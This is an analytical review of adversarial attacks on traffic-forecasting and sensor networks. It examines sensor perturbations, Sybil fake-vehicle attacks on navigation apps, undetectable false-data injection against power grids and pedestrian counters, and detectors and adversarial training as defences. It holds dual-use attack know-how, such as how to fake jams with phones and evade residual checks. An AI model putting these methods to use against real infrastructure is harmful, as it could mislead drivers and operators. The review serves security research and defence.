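Ali and colleagues simulated a physical attacker who knows the model but cannot write to its inputs. They gave the attacker 20 queries to the model and between 500 and 15,000 devices, then compared PGD with the consistent-valid attack. With few devices, PGD did better on all three models, meaning that the forecasts came closer to the target under the paper's formula. More of PGD's inputs also failed the validity check. Ali and colleagues suggest that PGD gained from breaking the validity rule, and that deriving outflow from inflow limits an attacker most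 when devices are few.

The failed checks matter more in a physical attack than in a digital one, because an attacker who moves devices cannot create arrivals without departures. The simulation limited the number of devices but apparently not how they moved, so PGD's lead at small budgets comes partly from attacks that nobody could carry out.

Ali and colleagues also argue that a constant perturbation spares the attacker from repeatedly moving devices or switching them on and off. But inflow and outflow count movements, so a phone that stays in a cell adds nothing to either. In the three-cell example, the attack gave cell C five extra departures and no extra arrivals every half-hour. A physical attacker would have to keep supplying C with new devices or bring the old ones back, and the return trips would add arrivals that are not part of the perturbation. With a fixed set of devices, the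 attacker can only sustain a perturbation that adds as many departures as arrivals to each cell.

### Is the number of devices impractical?

Ali and colleagues conclude that a physical attack needs "an impractically large number" of devices, particularly when the operator checks the inputs. Arithmetic supports this conclusion if the attacker wants to change the forecast for the whole city. If 15,000 devices each cross one cell border in a half-hour, they add about 15 arrivals per cell, or an ε of 0.015. Adding 100 arrivals to every cell, the largest budget in the digital tests, would take 102,400 crossings, while the fleet behind TaxiBJ had only about 34,000 taxis.

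An attacker interested in one district needs far fewer phones. Twenty phones that cross the border between cells A and B every three minutes would add 100 arrivals to A in each half-hour, provided the trackers record every crossing. They would also add 100 departures from A, and the same numbers in B, so they could continue all day without accumulating in either cell. The experiment did not test how far this would move the forecast for A, because its targets were forecasts for the entire city.

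The limit of 20 queries is also hard to justify. Anyone who has the model's weights can run a private copy as often as they like, and the digital attacks took 500 steps. The experiment therefore limits both devices and computation, although the limit on computation would not constrain a real attacker with the same access.

Ali and colleagues found lower losses in the device experiment than in the digital one, and attribute them to the attacker's limited devices and queries. But under their formula, a lower loss means that the attacker got closer to the target, which would be surprising for the weaker attacker. The two experiments may have used different targets or scales, in which case we can't compare their losses. The paper also sets no threshold for success, so we can't tell from it how many devices an attacker needs to succeed.

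How the provider collects data may matter more than how many devices an attacker has. TaxiBJ counts taxis that carry trackers, so a person carrying a bag of phones through Beijing would not appear in it. A service that accepts reports from any phone is much easier to influence.

### Taking over a tenth of the sensors

On a sensor network, an attacker might control a few devices completely and the rest not at all. This is the setting of the 2022 attack by Liu and colleagues, who considered it impractical to manipulate hundreds of data sources at the same time. Their attack works as follows:

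1. Estimate the latest readings from earlier ones, in case the attacker does not have them yet.
2. Forecast the next hour from these readings and add random noise of up to a tenth of ε, as a stand-in for the true future.
3. For a batch of 64 windows, compute how the forecast error changes with each sensor's readings. Average these gradients, set the negative ones to zero and combine the rest into one score per sensor.
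4. Select the 10% of sensors with the highest scores, about 32 of the 325 on PEMS-BAY.
5. Run PGD on those sensors alone, with five steps of 0.1 and a limit of 0.5.

Without the noise in step 2, the forecast would start out equal to its stand-in, so the error would be zero and the attack would have no gradient to follow.

Step 3 discards negative gradients, which indicate that lowering a speed would increase the error. The ranking therefore seems to undervalue the sensors that would be most useful for faking a jam, even though PGD can lower speeds in step 5.

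This is the grey-box attack that raised the error on PEMS-BAY from 1.975 to 6.133. The model under attack was Graph WaveNet, a graph network that learns some of its own links between sensors. Liu and colleagues call the increase a degradation of 67.8%, because they divide it by the error under attack:

(6.133 − 1.975) / 6.133 = 67.8%

Dividing by the original error, as is usual, gives an increase of 211%, so the error roughly tripled. On the paper's scale, an error ten times the original would count as a degradation of 90%, and no attack could reach 100%. On METR-LA, the best version of the attack raised the same model's error by only a quarter, from 6.35 to 7.94.

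The table compares the method with standard PGD on randomly chosen sensors. It gives the mean absolute error of four graph-based forecasters on PEMS-BAY.

| Model | No attack | PGD, random sensors | Ranked sensors, full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph WaveNet | 1.98 | 4.99 | 6.13 |
| STGCN | 2.83 | 5.79 | 9.34 |
| ASTGCN | 2.36 | 5.23 | 5.26 |
| MTGNN | 2.15 | 5.47 | 14.96 |

The ranking explains only part of the difference. Graph WaveNet's error still reached 5.90 when Liu and colleagues kept their perturbation method but chose the sensors at random, compared with only 4.60 when they kept the ranking but used ordinary PGD noise. For this model, an attacker who controls an arbitrary tenth of the network can do almost as much damage as one who picks the best sensors. Liu and colleagues did not report the same test for MTGNN, where the full method had its largest advantage.

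The size of the changes is harder to defend. If the speed range is 0 to 80 miles per hour, the budget of 0.5 lets an attacker change a sensor's reading on a clear road from 65 to 25, which an operator would notice.

The method also gives the attacker more than live control of a fixed 10% of the sensors. It recomputes the ranking as traffic changes, so an attacker might need 32 sensors in the morning and a different 32 in the evening. It also alters all twelve past readings of each selected sensor, although a live attacker can't change readings that have already arrived. A fairer test would fix the set of sensors in advance and allow one false value per timestamp.

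Liu and colleagues then trained Graph WaveNet on inputs altered by their attack, as a defence. Under four other attacks, the retrained model had errors of about 2.45 to 2.47, compared with about 6.15 for the original. Its error without an attack rose only from 2.03 to 2.09. However, the four attacks targeted sensors picked at random or by their position in the road network. The comparison leaves out the attack based on the paper's own gradient ranking, which was the strongest available.

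### How far a false reading spreads

Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much an attack can change the output of a graph network:

‖Z − Z′‖² ≤ (λβC)^(2L) · ε² · η

Z is the final layer's output without an attack, and Z′ is its output with one. The table describes the factors on the right-hand side and shows how the limit grows for a network with three layers.

| Factor | Meaning | Effect of doubling it |
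|---|---|---|
| λ | The most that any layer's weights can stretch a signal | 64 times |
| β | The steepest slope of the activation function, which is 1 for relu | 64 times |
| C | The number of links at the best-connected sensor | 64 times |
| ε | The perturbation budget | 4 times |
| η | The number of attacked sensors | 2 times |

The proof bounds how much each of the L layers can amplify the change. Each sensor's new value is a sum over at most C neighbours, and the square of such a sum can be up to C times the sum of the squares. Each sensor also contributes to at most C of these sums, which gives a second factor of C. The weights contribute a factor of λ² and the activation function a factor of β². One layer can therefore multiply the squared change by at most (λβC)², and all L layers together by at most (λβC)²ᴸ.

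The limit is usually too high to be useful. With λ = β = 1, ten links at the best-connected sensor, three layers, ε = 0.5 and 32 attacked sensors, the formula allows a squared change of 8 million. But two forecasts of twelve speeds for each of 325 sensors, all between 0 and 1, can differ by at most 3,900 on the same measure. The limit for the attacks in the experiments would be higher still, because ε bounds the change to a sensor's whole window in the proof, but to each of the twelve readings in the experiments. An upper limit also can't show that any attack does as much damage as the limit allows.

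*Adversarial Diffusion Attacks on Graph-based Traffic Prediction Models* (Zhu, Feng and colleagues, 2021) shows that in a model with L graph layers, a false reading can affect forecasts at most L links away, because each layer mixes a sensor's values only with those of its direct neighbours. Most traffic models have no more than three such layers. In the paper's tests with one attacked sensor, the effect fell mainly on that sensor and on those one or two links away. Damaging forecasts across a whole road network therefore requires false readings scattered across it, while a local attack, such as Zhang's 2026 attack on chosen corridors, needs only nearby ones. The links don't have to follow the roads, however, and a model that learns its own graph may connect sensors on opposite sides of a city.

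### Attacking without the model's weights

Zhu and colleagues call their own method a diffusion attack. It tries to lower forecast speeds across a network by falsifying a few sensors or road segments. The attacker may cut a chosen reading to zero or raise it by up to half, and does not know the model's weights, so the method has to estimate the gradient from forecasts alone:

g = ( Φ(U + cΔ) − Φ(U − cΔ) ) / (2cΔ)

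U is the current perturbation, Φ measures how much it changes the forecasts, c is a small step, and Δ contains a random +1 or −1 for each attacked reading. Suppose c is 1. If raising the first reading and lowering the second gives a Φ of 6, and doing the reverse gives 2, the estimate is +2 for the first reading and −2 for the second. Either value might be wrong, since only one of the readings may have affected Φ, but the errors tend to cancel out over many random patterns.

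Zhu and colleagues used 60,000 queries for one attack, with two trial forecasts in each of 30,000 steps. A public service that publishes a new forecast every five minutes would take 208 days to produce that many forecasts, and the traffic would be different each time. The attacker therefore needs a private copy of the model or an interface that accepts made-up inputs. Zhu and colleagues recommend updating the model frequently, which would make this trial and error harder.

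Attacking a sensor uses up an amount of the attack budget equal to the sensor's number of links. The algorithm estimates the effect of attacking each sensor, divides it by that number, and selects the sensors with the highest results until it has used up the budget. The table shows the average change in forecast speed, in kilometres per hour, for a budget of 50.

| Model | Los Angeles, random | Los Angeles, selected | Hong Kong, random | Hong Kong, selected |
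|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST-GCN | 1.06 | 5.46 | 14.61 | 23.34 |
| T-GCN | 1.31 | 4.36 | 8.74 | 12.21 |
| A3T-GCN | 1.86 | 12.74 | 20.42 | 32.86 |

The largest change is almost three-quarters of Hong Kong's average speed of 45 kilometres per hour. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Hong Kong's models are more vulnerable because traffic there changes drastically within a day. A simpler explanation is that the same budget covers more of the Hong Kong network. Sensors in the Los Angeles data have 14 links on average, while roads in the Hong Kong data have 2. A budget of 50 links therefore covers three or four average sensors out of 207 in Los Angeles, but 25 average roads out of 179 in Hong Kong. The same problem affects the comparison with random selection, because a method that favours sensors with few links can attack more of them. Fixing the number of attacked sensors would remove the problem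 from both comparisons.

They also recommend dropout, which hides random parts of the input during training, to make models more robust. Dropout helped against their own attack in only three of the six combinations of model and city. For one of these, A3T-GCN in Los Angeles, the attack's effect fell from 12.74 to 3.07 kilometres per hour. But that model's accuracy on ordinary data also fell, from 89% to 73%, so it may have resisted false readings only because it had become less responsive to all readings.

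### Fake vehicles in navigation services

The most direct evidence of what attackers can do comes from navigation services, which estimate traffic from reports sent by users' phones. In a Sybil attack, one person pretends to be many users. *Digital Eyes on the Road* (Tavori, Turkcan et al., 2026) recounts a student demonstration from March 2014 that made the navigation app Waze display a nonexistent traffic jam and suggest other routes. The students used simulated phones on campus roads to limit the effect on other drivers. *Exploiting Social Navigation* (Ben Sinai, Partush et al.) describes a Sybil attack on Waze in which many "bot drivers" sent false positions.

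*Defending against Sybil Devices in Crowdsourced Mapping Services* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2016) reports that a single simulated device, posing as a vehicle, caused Waze to show false congestion and reroute traffic. According to SC Magazine, the researchers worked in the middle of the night and stopped whenever a real user came within 10 miles. These conditions favoured the attacker because no genuine reports contradicted the false ones. Mobile World Live reported Waze's response that it was constantly adding safeguards and that news coverage of the research contained "a few severe misconceptions".

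A simple average shows why genuine traffic matters. Suppose that n real vehicles travel at speed v and m fake ones report speed u. The service would then estimate

(n·v + m·u) / (n + m)

If the real vehicles travel at 50 kilometres per hour and the fake ones at 5, an attacker who can only add reports needs two fake vehicles for every real one to bring the average down to 20.

By this calculation, Simon Weckert's 99 phones would outweigh up to 49 cars, though Google may not use a simple average. Weckert told Android Authority that each phone had its own Google account and SIM card. Tavori and colleagues report that the red line appeared on the map after about an hour, and that Google acknowledged it did not explicitly filter out such an arrangement at the time. The work won a prize at the Japan Media Arts Festival, and the prize citation stresses that the false jam could send real cars along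 another route. If the account is accurate, the experiment got past the limits on sign and number with second-hand hardware and no knowledge of Google's model. It changed the map of current traffic, so any forecaster that used this map as input would have started from the same error.

Nobody can ethically test a large attack on real drivers, so *On the Impact of Sybil-based Attacks on Mobile Crowdsensing for Transportation* (Söderhäll, Alimadadi and Papadimitratos, 2025) simulated a day of traffic in Ingolstadt, Germany, with 187,500 vehicles, half of which used a navigation service. When fake vehicles made up 3% of the service's users, average travel time rose by up to 20%. This figure seems to describe drivers who would otherwise have used the targeted roads, since the study compares those drivers with and without the attack. The attack was weaker when more genuine users were on these roads,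 as the formula predicts.

The simulated service averaged reports from the last five minutes and had no defence against fake users. Söderhäll and colleagues write that, as far as they know, commercial services have not introduced any of the defences researchers have proposed. This is hard to reconcile with Waze's 2016 reply, but companies rarely describe their filters, and outsiders cannot easily check either claim.

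Tavori and colleagues doubt that better checks on phones would be enough. Verifying that a phone is genuine does not show where it is, and a patient attacker can keep false traffic within the normal variation of rush hours and bad weather. They therefore compare the phone data with vehicle counts from street cameras, which an attacker would have to manipulate separately. Their system learns how each camera's count normally varies with the congestion that the traffic company TomTom reports on nearby roads, and raises an alarm when the two are inconsistent for long enough.

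The detection system was tested on data from more than 200 cameras in Manhattan, with false congestion added to TomTom's figures. It detected 91.5% of attacks that raised the congestion value by 0.05, and about 99% of stronger ones. The false congestion was added to recorded data, so the test did not include an attacker who knew about the cameras and adjusted the false traffic to account for them.

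Many streets have no camera. To test whether nearby cameras could fill the gaps, Tavori and colleagues ignored one camera at a time and looked at the intersections around it. In 96.68% of time intervals, the nearby cameras still gave a usable signal of heavy traffic. That signal describes the area rather than the street without a camera, so an attacker could still exaggerate a jam on one street in a busy district.

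## False readings that imitate real congestion

Speed readings have no equivalent of the neighbour-flow condition, because cars can slow down at one sensor without any change at the next. A reading of 20 miles per hour is always possible, so an operator can judge only how plausible it is, by checking whether nearby roads have slowed too and whether the speed changed smoothly. An attacker who wants to fake a jam therefore has to falsify the readings along a whole stretch of road.

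Zhang's attack follows this principle and has no budget ε, so a sensor under attack may report any speed within its range. He argues that electromagnetic interference could make a road loop register a vehicle that isn't there, or miss a real one, without anyone touching the loop.

### The false jam as an optimisation problem

The attacker targets a corridor of five connected sensors and also falsifies the sensors directly linked to them, which Zhang calls the halo. The attack looks for the changes that minimise

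J + 0.02·S + 1.0·N + 0.3·R

- J is the distance between the model's forecasts for the five target sensors and a jam that the attacker has chosen.
- S is the total size of the injection, the sum of all the changes without their signs.
- N is disagreement with neighbours: the gap between each sensor's reading and the average of its neighbours' readings, added over all sensors.
- R is roughness, the sum of | z(t) − 2z(t−1) + z(t−2) |, where z(t) is a sensor's reading at time t.

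In an invented example, every sensor on a long road reads 65 miles per hour and has one neighbour on each side. The attacker lowers the five targets to 45, with or without lowering the halo sensor at each end. The table gives the penalties for a single moment.

| | Halo | Five targets | Halo | S | N | 0.02·S + N |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 65 | 65 | 65 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Targets only | 65 | 45 | 65 | 100 | 40 | 42 |
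| Targets and halo | 55 | 45 | 55 | 120 | 20 | 22.4 |

Lowering the halo makes the injection larger but halves the disagreement, so the total penalty falls.

Roughness (R) measures how much the rate of change changes. If a sensor drops from 65 to 45 in one step and stays there, R is 40, because the drop contributes 20 when it begins and 20 when it ends. If the sensor instead falls by 5 per reading over four readings, the fall contributes only 5 at each end, so R is 10.

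Lowering all twelve readings in the window by 20 adds nothing to R. The formula limits which sensors the attacker can falsify but not which of their readings, so the attacker can rewrite the past hour. An operator who had stored that hour would see that a reading of 65 had become 45, which breaks window consistency. On a live feed, the attacker would have to build up the false jam one reading at a time.

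The attack also needs sensors beyond the five targets. Sensors in the Los Angeles data of Zhu and colleagues had 14 links on average. If Zhang's graph is similar, a single target and its direct neighbours would average 15 sensors, or 7% of METR-LA. Zhang criticises earlier studies for letting the attacker alter readings across 20% of a city.

### Training against one attack and facing another

The usual defence is adversarial training, in which the model is attacked during training and learns to forecast correctly from the altered inputs. Liu, Zhang and Liu (2023), in *Robust Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting with Reinforced Dynamic Adversarial Training*, developed a version for traffic called RDAT. It attacks a tenth of the sensors in each round, with ε = 0.5 on data scaled from 0 to 1. A second network learns which sensors to attack. The forecaster also learns to match the forecasts its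 previous version made from unaltered data, so that it can still handle earlier attacks. Attacking more sensors during training did not help, and training became unstable when 80% were attacked.

On PEMS-BAY, a PGD attack on a random fifth of the sensors raised Graph WaveNet's average error from 1.78 to 6.42 miles per hour. With RDAT, the error was 2.02 under this attack and 1.80 without it. RDAT also lowered the error from 7.82 to 2.09 under the gradient-ranked attack, which Liu and colleagues had left out of their 2022 test of adversarial training.

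These are averages over the whole network, where four out of five sensors reported their true readings. Zhang measured the error only at the five targets of his attack. The table gives this error in miles per hour for five graph-based models. Without an attack, it is about 2 on PEMS-BAY and between 4 and 6.5 on METR-LA.

| Dataset and model | No defence | RDAT | Trained on this attack | Trained on this attack, plus detector |
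|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEMS-BAY: Graph WaveNet | 41.1 | 39.7 | 14.3 | 11.9 |
| PEMS-BAY: STGCN | 47.3 | 45.5 | 13.7 | 12.6 |
| PEMS-BAY: DCRNN | 56.5 | 48.7 | 17.2 | 15.0 |
| PEMS-BAY: STTN | 40.2 | 20.4 | 7.1 | 5.6 |
| PEMS-BAY: STAGGCN | 76.4 | 72.0 | 34.2 | 27.1 |
| METR-LA: Graph WaveNet | 30.5 | 28.5 | 29.3 | 26.6 |
| METR-LA: STGCN | 29.7 | 33.0 | 26.4 | 26.4 |
| METR-LA: DCRNN | 41.2 | 32.9 | 25.9 | 20.0 |
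| METR-LA: STTN | 29.3 | 30.7 | 20.9 | 21.8 |
| METR-LA: STAGGCN | 105.0 | 97.2 | 59.3 | 50.0 |

RDAT hardly helped Graph WaveNet against Zhang's attack. One likely reason is that RDAT trains on false readings scattered across the network, where most false sensors have some accurate neighbours that the model can learn to rely on, while Zhang's attack falsifies the neighbours as well. But RDAT halved STTN's error on PEMS-BAY, so Zhang's description of it as "nearly useless" against this attack is too strong.

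The third dataset, PeMS-D4, records vehicle counts at 307 sensors. A low count can mean a jam or an empty road, so a false jam is harder to define. RDAT increased the error for three of the five models, but it gave STTN the lowest error of any defence, at 13.6 vehicles per five minutes compared with 17.2 for the detector.

Some of the errors in the table are larger than any normal road speed. If true speeds lie between 0 and 80, a forecast in the same range can't be off by more than 80. STAGGCN's average error of 105 therefore means it forecast negative speeds or speeds far above 80. An operator could reduce such errors by limiting forecasts to the possible range.

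### Giving the forecaster a suspicion score

Zhang's own defence adds a detector to a forecaster already trained on the attack. For each sensor, the detector computes the gaps between the sensor's reading and the downstream and upstream averages, along with the roughness of the sensor's recent readings. A graph network turns these numbers into a suspicion score between 0 and 1.

A small network called an adapter then computes a correction from the score, the gaps and the neighbours' average, and adds it to the forecaster's input. The correction starts at zero. Zhang trains the detector and adapter against new attacks on the whole system while keeping the forecaster's weights fixed. He chose this over replacing suspicious readings with the neighbours' average because that average doesn't help when the neighbours' readings are also false.

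The detector lowered the error in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Both exceptions are on METR-LA, which Zhang calls the noisiest of the three networks. For STGCN, the detector brought no improvement in validation, so the procedure used the forecaster without it. For STTN, the error rose from 20.9 to 21.8 because the attacker exploited the adapter.

Most of the protection comes from training the model on the attack. On PEMS-BAY, this training reduced Graph WaveNet's error by 26.8 miles per hour, and the detector reduced it by another 2.4. On METR-LA, the two together lowered the same model's error only from 30.5 to 26.6 miles per hour.

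Zhang also widened the halo to two and three links, widths that neither defence had been trained on. He reports that the detector's advantage grows as the attack widens, which holds for Graph WaveNet on both datasets he tested. But for STGCN on PEMS-BAY, the advantage rose from 1.1 to 3.3 and then fell to 2.0, while the error with the detector grew from 12.6 to 32.8. This model was therefore poorly protected against the widest attack, with or without the detector.

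### A slowdown of ten miles per hour

In a case study on PEMS-BAY, the attacker lowered the speed readings on a five-sensor corridor from 68.7 to 58.6 miles per hour. The undefended Graph WaveNet then forecast a jam at 31 miles per hour, while the true speed was 68.1. Zhang writes that the attack makes a five-mile trip 26% longer. The table gives the travel time for each forecast.

| | Speed (mph) | Time for five miles | Increase |
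|---|---|---|---|
| True speed | 68.1 | 4 min 24 s | |
| Forecast with no defence | 31 | 9 min 41 s | 120% |
| Forecast after training on this attack | 53.9 | 5 min 34 s | 26% |
| Forecast with the detector added | 60.3 | 4 min 59 s | 13% |
| The false readings themselves | 58.6 | 5 min 7 s | 16% |

The 26% belongs to the model trained on the attack. For the undefended model, the predicted travel time more than doubles.

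The last row shows the result for a navigation service that has no forecasting model and repeats the latest readings. It would overestimate the trip by 16%, less than both the undefended model and the one trained on the attack. Most of the damage to the undefended forecast therefore comes from the model's reaction to the false readings, and only a small part from the false slowdown itself. This reaction would be reasonable if genuine slowdowns of ten miles per hour were usually followed by a jam. Comparing the model's forecasts after genuine slowdowns of the same size would settle this.

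### Why the detector can find a "valid" jam

Zhang's detector flagged 62% to 100% of attacks and none of the slowest quarter of genuine inputs, although he calls the false jam a valid input that a forecaster can't reject without also rejecting real congestion. The detector's AUC was between 0.996 and 1. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen attack gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen genuine input, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Zhang also writes that an injection strong enough to matter is not physically consistent, which contradicts his claim that the false jam is valid.

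Zhang describes the attack as "on-manifold", meaning it stays within the set of realistic inputs. The idea comes from *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018), which found that ordinary adversarial examples fall outside this set but that others exist inside it. If Zhang's false jams closely resembled real ones, a detector reading the same data would often confuse the two. Each false reading is valid because a working sensor could report it, but the readings as a group evidently differ from real traffic.

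One difference from real congestion is at the edges of a false slowdown. If the slowdown is surrounded by free-flowing traffic, its readings can't all equal the average of their neighbours. Suppose they did, and that every unaltered sensor read 65. The lowest reading could equal its neighbours' average only if all those neighbours were just as low. The same would apply to their neighbours, and so on until the chain reached an unaltered sensor, which reads 65. The lowest reading would therefore be 65, and there would be no slowdown.

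Real jams can have sharp edges too. At the back of a queue, traffic can go from full speed to a crawl between one sensor and the next, so the detector needs more than a sharp edge to identify an attack.

In the case study, Zhang explains that the false readings were far below what the adjacent sensors implied. But the attacker also controlled the sensors next to the corridor and could have lowered their readings further. The detector gave high scores only to the corridor, not the halo, which suggests that the false jam was already inconsistent inside the area the attacker controlled. The attack penalizes disagreement but doesn't rule it out, so it can produce some disagreement if that lowers the forecast.

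The attack also omits part of what the detector checks. Under the paper's definitions, the neighbour average in N equals the detector's downstream average, and no term in the attack penalises disagreement with upstream sensors.

Zhang's other explanation is that the false readings were too smooth. This happens because R measures the roughness of the altered readings, not the changes. Genuine readings of 66, 64, 67 and 65 have a roughness of 10. Lowering each by 20 leaves the roughness at 10, but replacing them all with 45 reduces it to zero. The formula therefore pushes the attack toward a flat line that no real sensor would produce.

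Pialla, Ismail Fawaz and colleagues (2023) had avoided this problem in *Time series adversarial attacks* by penalising differences between the changes made to successive readings. Lowering every reading by 20 incurs no penalty, while flattening the line incurs a penalty of 7. When they attacked a time-series classifier on 128 datasets, smooth changes were harder to detect than unsmoothed ones, but fooled the classifier less often on almost all the datasets. Their penalty would preserve the natural variation in Zhang's readings and might make his attack harder to detect.

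The genuine inputs in his comparison may also have been too easy to recognize as genuine. The slowest quarter of the data probably consists mostly of ordinary rush hours, which the detector had seen in training. A crash at an unusual time would look more like the attack, and Zhang concedes that the detector could flag one. A harder test would be to copy the readings from a real jam into the same corridor on a quiet day. The false jam would have realistic noise and a realistic shape, so the detector could identify it only by its edges.

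### An attacker who knows about the detector

Zhang also tested an attacker who tries to keep the suspicion score low while distorting the forecast. For Graph WaveNet on PEMS-BAY, this raised the error with the detector from 11.9 to 13.6. The model trained on the attack but without a detector has an error of 14.2, so the attacker cut the detector's advantage over that model by about three-quarters, from 2.3 to 0.6. Zhang nevertheless says that the attacker gains little, because the error with the detector is still below 14.2.

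Zhang reports that the error rose from 5.1 to 23.8 as the number of attack steps increased from 10 to 80. He uses this to rule out gradient masking, in which a defence only appears to work because it hides useful gradients from the attacker. However, his main tests use 40 steps. If the 80-step figure comes from the same model and dataset, doubling the steps doubles the error reported in the main table. The comparison between defences would have been more convincing if he had continued each attack until the error stopped rising.

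### When the alarm is the only limit

Zhang's penalties discourage implausible readings but do not forbid them. Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models for Forecasting*, set a hard limit instead. Their attacker can make changes of any size, as long as the detector raises no more alarms than it would on genuine data. They consider this more realistic than limiting the size of the changes, because a real attacker mainly needs to avoid detection.

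Anand and Pappas's forecaster, Spacetime, is a state-space model. It keeps a set of numbers that summarise the past, updates them with each new reading through linear equations, and computes the forecast from them. It reads one series at a time, so it cannot check a false reading against neighbouring sensors. Anand and Pappas test two detectors. One uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses the input and reconstructs it, and raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. The other raises an alarm when the forecast is too far from the measured values.

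One of their datasets covers San Francisco traffic. The *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive* (2021) describes it as 862 hourly series of road occupancy, the share of time a vehicle is over the detector. The model takes 84 hours as input and forecasts the next 12.

| Attack and detector | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|
| No attack | 0.012 |
| PGD, autoencoder | 0.069 |
| PGD, autoencoder, after adversarial training | 0.065 |
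| PGD, forecast-error detector | 0.069 |
| Attack without the model, forecast-error detector | 0.261 |

Adversarial training reduced the error under attack by only 5% and increased the error on genuine data by about as much. PGD did the same damage under two very different detectors, which suggests that the number of steps limited the attack before either detector did.

The attack in the last row multiplies all the readings in the window by the same factor and needs no access to the model. It relies on the forecast growing in the same proportion. Suppose the true occupancy will be 0.05 in each of the next 12 hours. The forecast-error detector takes the square root of the sum of the 12 squared errors, and its threshold for this dataset is 1. An error of 0.288 in every hour stays just below that threshold. The attacker can therefore raise the forecast from 0.05 to about 0.34 by making the past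 readings almost seven times as high.

The threshold therefore allows an average error 24 times the normal one. The attack reached 90% of this maximum, so its success mostly reflects how loose the detector was. The attack also used the true values for the next 12 hours to choose the factor. A live attacker would have to estimate those values, although daily traffic patterns would help.

In a test on electricity data, the autoencoder allowed a total error of 225 kilowatts, compared with 108 for the forecast-error detector. It also raised more false alarms, four to five a month compared with two to three a year. Anand and Pappas conclude that the autoencoder offers better protection, because each unit of change in the input caused less forecast error. But an attacker limited only by the alarm has no reason to keep the changes small.

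## How far a conservation law limits a hidden attacker

An attacker limited only by an alarm would ideally use false readings that do not affect the alarm at all. Such readings are easy to compute for power grids. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, showed that an attacker who knows a grid's equations can change the operator's estimate of the grid's state without changing the error that the operator checks. Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues measured how much freedom such an attacker has among Melbourne's pedestrian counters, where the equations require flows to balance at street junctions.

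### False readings that agree with each other

A grid operator cannot measure everything directly, so software estimates the grid's state from power meters. In the usual linear approximation,

y = Hθ + e

Here y is the list of meter readings, θ is the unknown state (the voltage angle at each connection point, or bus), e is meter error, and H is a matrix that depends on the grid's layout and the properties of its lines. The software finds the state θ̂ that best fits the readings. It raises an alarm if the residual, y − Hθ̂, is too large, because a faulty meter's reading usually conflicts with the others.

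An attacker can avoid any conflict by first choosing an error c for the estimated state and then adding δ = Hc to the readings. The best fit becomes θ̂ + c, and the new residual is

(y + Hc) − H(θ̂ + c) = y − Hθ̂

This is the old residual, so if the true readings pass the check, the false ones pass too, however large c is.

The same algebra works for any quantities linked by linear equations. In this invented example, two water pipes carrying 60 and 40 litres a second merge into one, and each of the three pipes has a meter.

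| Readings | Pipe 1 | Pipe 2 | Merged pipe | Best estimate for pipes 1 and 2 | Size of residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 60 | 40 | 100 | 60 and 40 | 0 |
| One false | 70 | 40 | 100 | 66.7 and 36.7 | 5.8 |
| Two false | 70 | 40 | 110 | 70 and 40 | 0 |

With m meters and n state variables, an attacker who controls any m − n + 1 meters can always construct a hidden attack. The other n − 1 meters impose only n − 1 conditions on the n entries of c, so some non-zero c satisfies them all. The formula gives two meters for the pipes and 824 for the largest grid that Liu, Ning and Reiter tested, which has 1,122 meters and 299 state variables.

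In all five standard test grids, which had between 9 and 300 buses, four meters were enough for an attacker who could choose which ones to take over. An attacker who had to use randomly chosen meters would need 30% to 70% of them for a reasonable chance of success. Finding the four meters took about a tenth of a second on the largest grid. Each meter's reading depends only on the part of the grid around it, so an attacker can introduce a local error by changing only nearby readings. For a bus at the end of a single power line, four meters are enough because only those at both ends of the line and at the two buses it connects have to change.

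The attacker must also know H and alter the readings before the software uses them, and Liu, Ning and Reiter concede that neither is easy. Attacks on water networks can require less knowledge. In *Breaking the Flow and the Bank*, Albustami and Taha (2025) designed false readings that satisfy the balance of mass and energy, using only information about the targeted sensors and the pipes connected to them. In simulations of two benchmark networks, these attacks raised operating costs and altered water flows for long periods without triggering an alarm.

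*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* shows that a power-grid operator can detect the attack if and only if it protects a set of basic measurements, meaning a set just large enough to determine the whole state. If those n readings are true, an undetected attack cannot change the state estimate (c = 0). On the 300-bus grid, the operator would have to protect 299 of the 1,122 meters. A city with a few dozen counters and thousands of streets has too few counters to form such a set.

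### Melbourne's streets as a network of flows

Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues represent central Melbourne as 4,013 junctions joined by 9,842 directed segments, with a separate segment for each walking direction on a street. The 58 counters cover both directions of 58 streets, which makes 116 segments, or 1.18% of the total. Their model estimates the number of people on every segment in every hour, including segments without a counter. At each junction n, the flows should satisfy

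people arriving − people leaving = sₙ

where sₙ is the net number of people who go from the street into buildings, stations and car parks there. The model assigns a door in the middle of a street to the nearer junction, and treats people still on their way at the end of the hour as part of sₙ. The grid version of conservation, by contrast, compares whole cells and needs no map of the streets.

A model that could set sₙ freely could explain any imbalance by inventing people who went indoors, so the estimate has a limit:

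ŝₙ = s̄ₙ · tanh( output of a small network )

The function tanh lies between −1 and 1, so ŝₙ stays between −s̄ₙ and s̄ₙ. Training penalises large values of the learned limit s̄ₙ. The small network's inputs include the number of entrances, nearby public transport stops and the hour of the day, but not the pedestrian counts, so false counts cannot change its output.

Each hour, the model predicts the new counts from its previous estimate, the weather and the calendar. When the actual counts arrive, it corrects its estimated flows on segments up to four steps away from each counter. The detector then computes

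score = forecast error + λ · conservation error

The forecast error adds up the squared gaps between predicted and reported counts, scaled by how much they normally vary. The conservation error adds up the squared gaps between each junction's estimated imbalance and ŝₙ. Because the gaps are squared, an unexplained imbalance of 10 people at one junction adds 100 to the conservation error, but an imbalance of one person at each of ten junctions adds only 10, so an attacker benefits from spreading the discrepancy across junctions. Setting λ to zero removes the conservation law from the detector, and the main experiments use λ = 10.

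To aim for false alarms in 1% of hours, Mogollon Gutierrez and colleagues set the threshold at roughly the 99th percentile of scores from the second half of 2022, a method called conformal calibration. With all 4,416 hours, this is the 4,373rd lowest score. Pedestrian habits changed, and the fixed threshold produced false alarms in 2.4% of the hours in 2023 and 2024. The adjustable threshold, which rises slightly after an alarm and falls after a quiet hour, reduced the rate to 1.1%.

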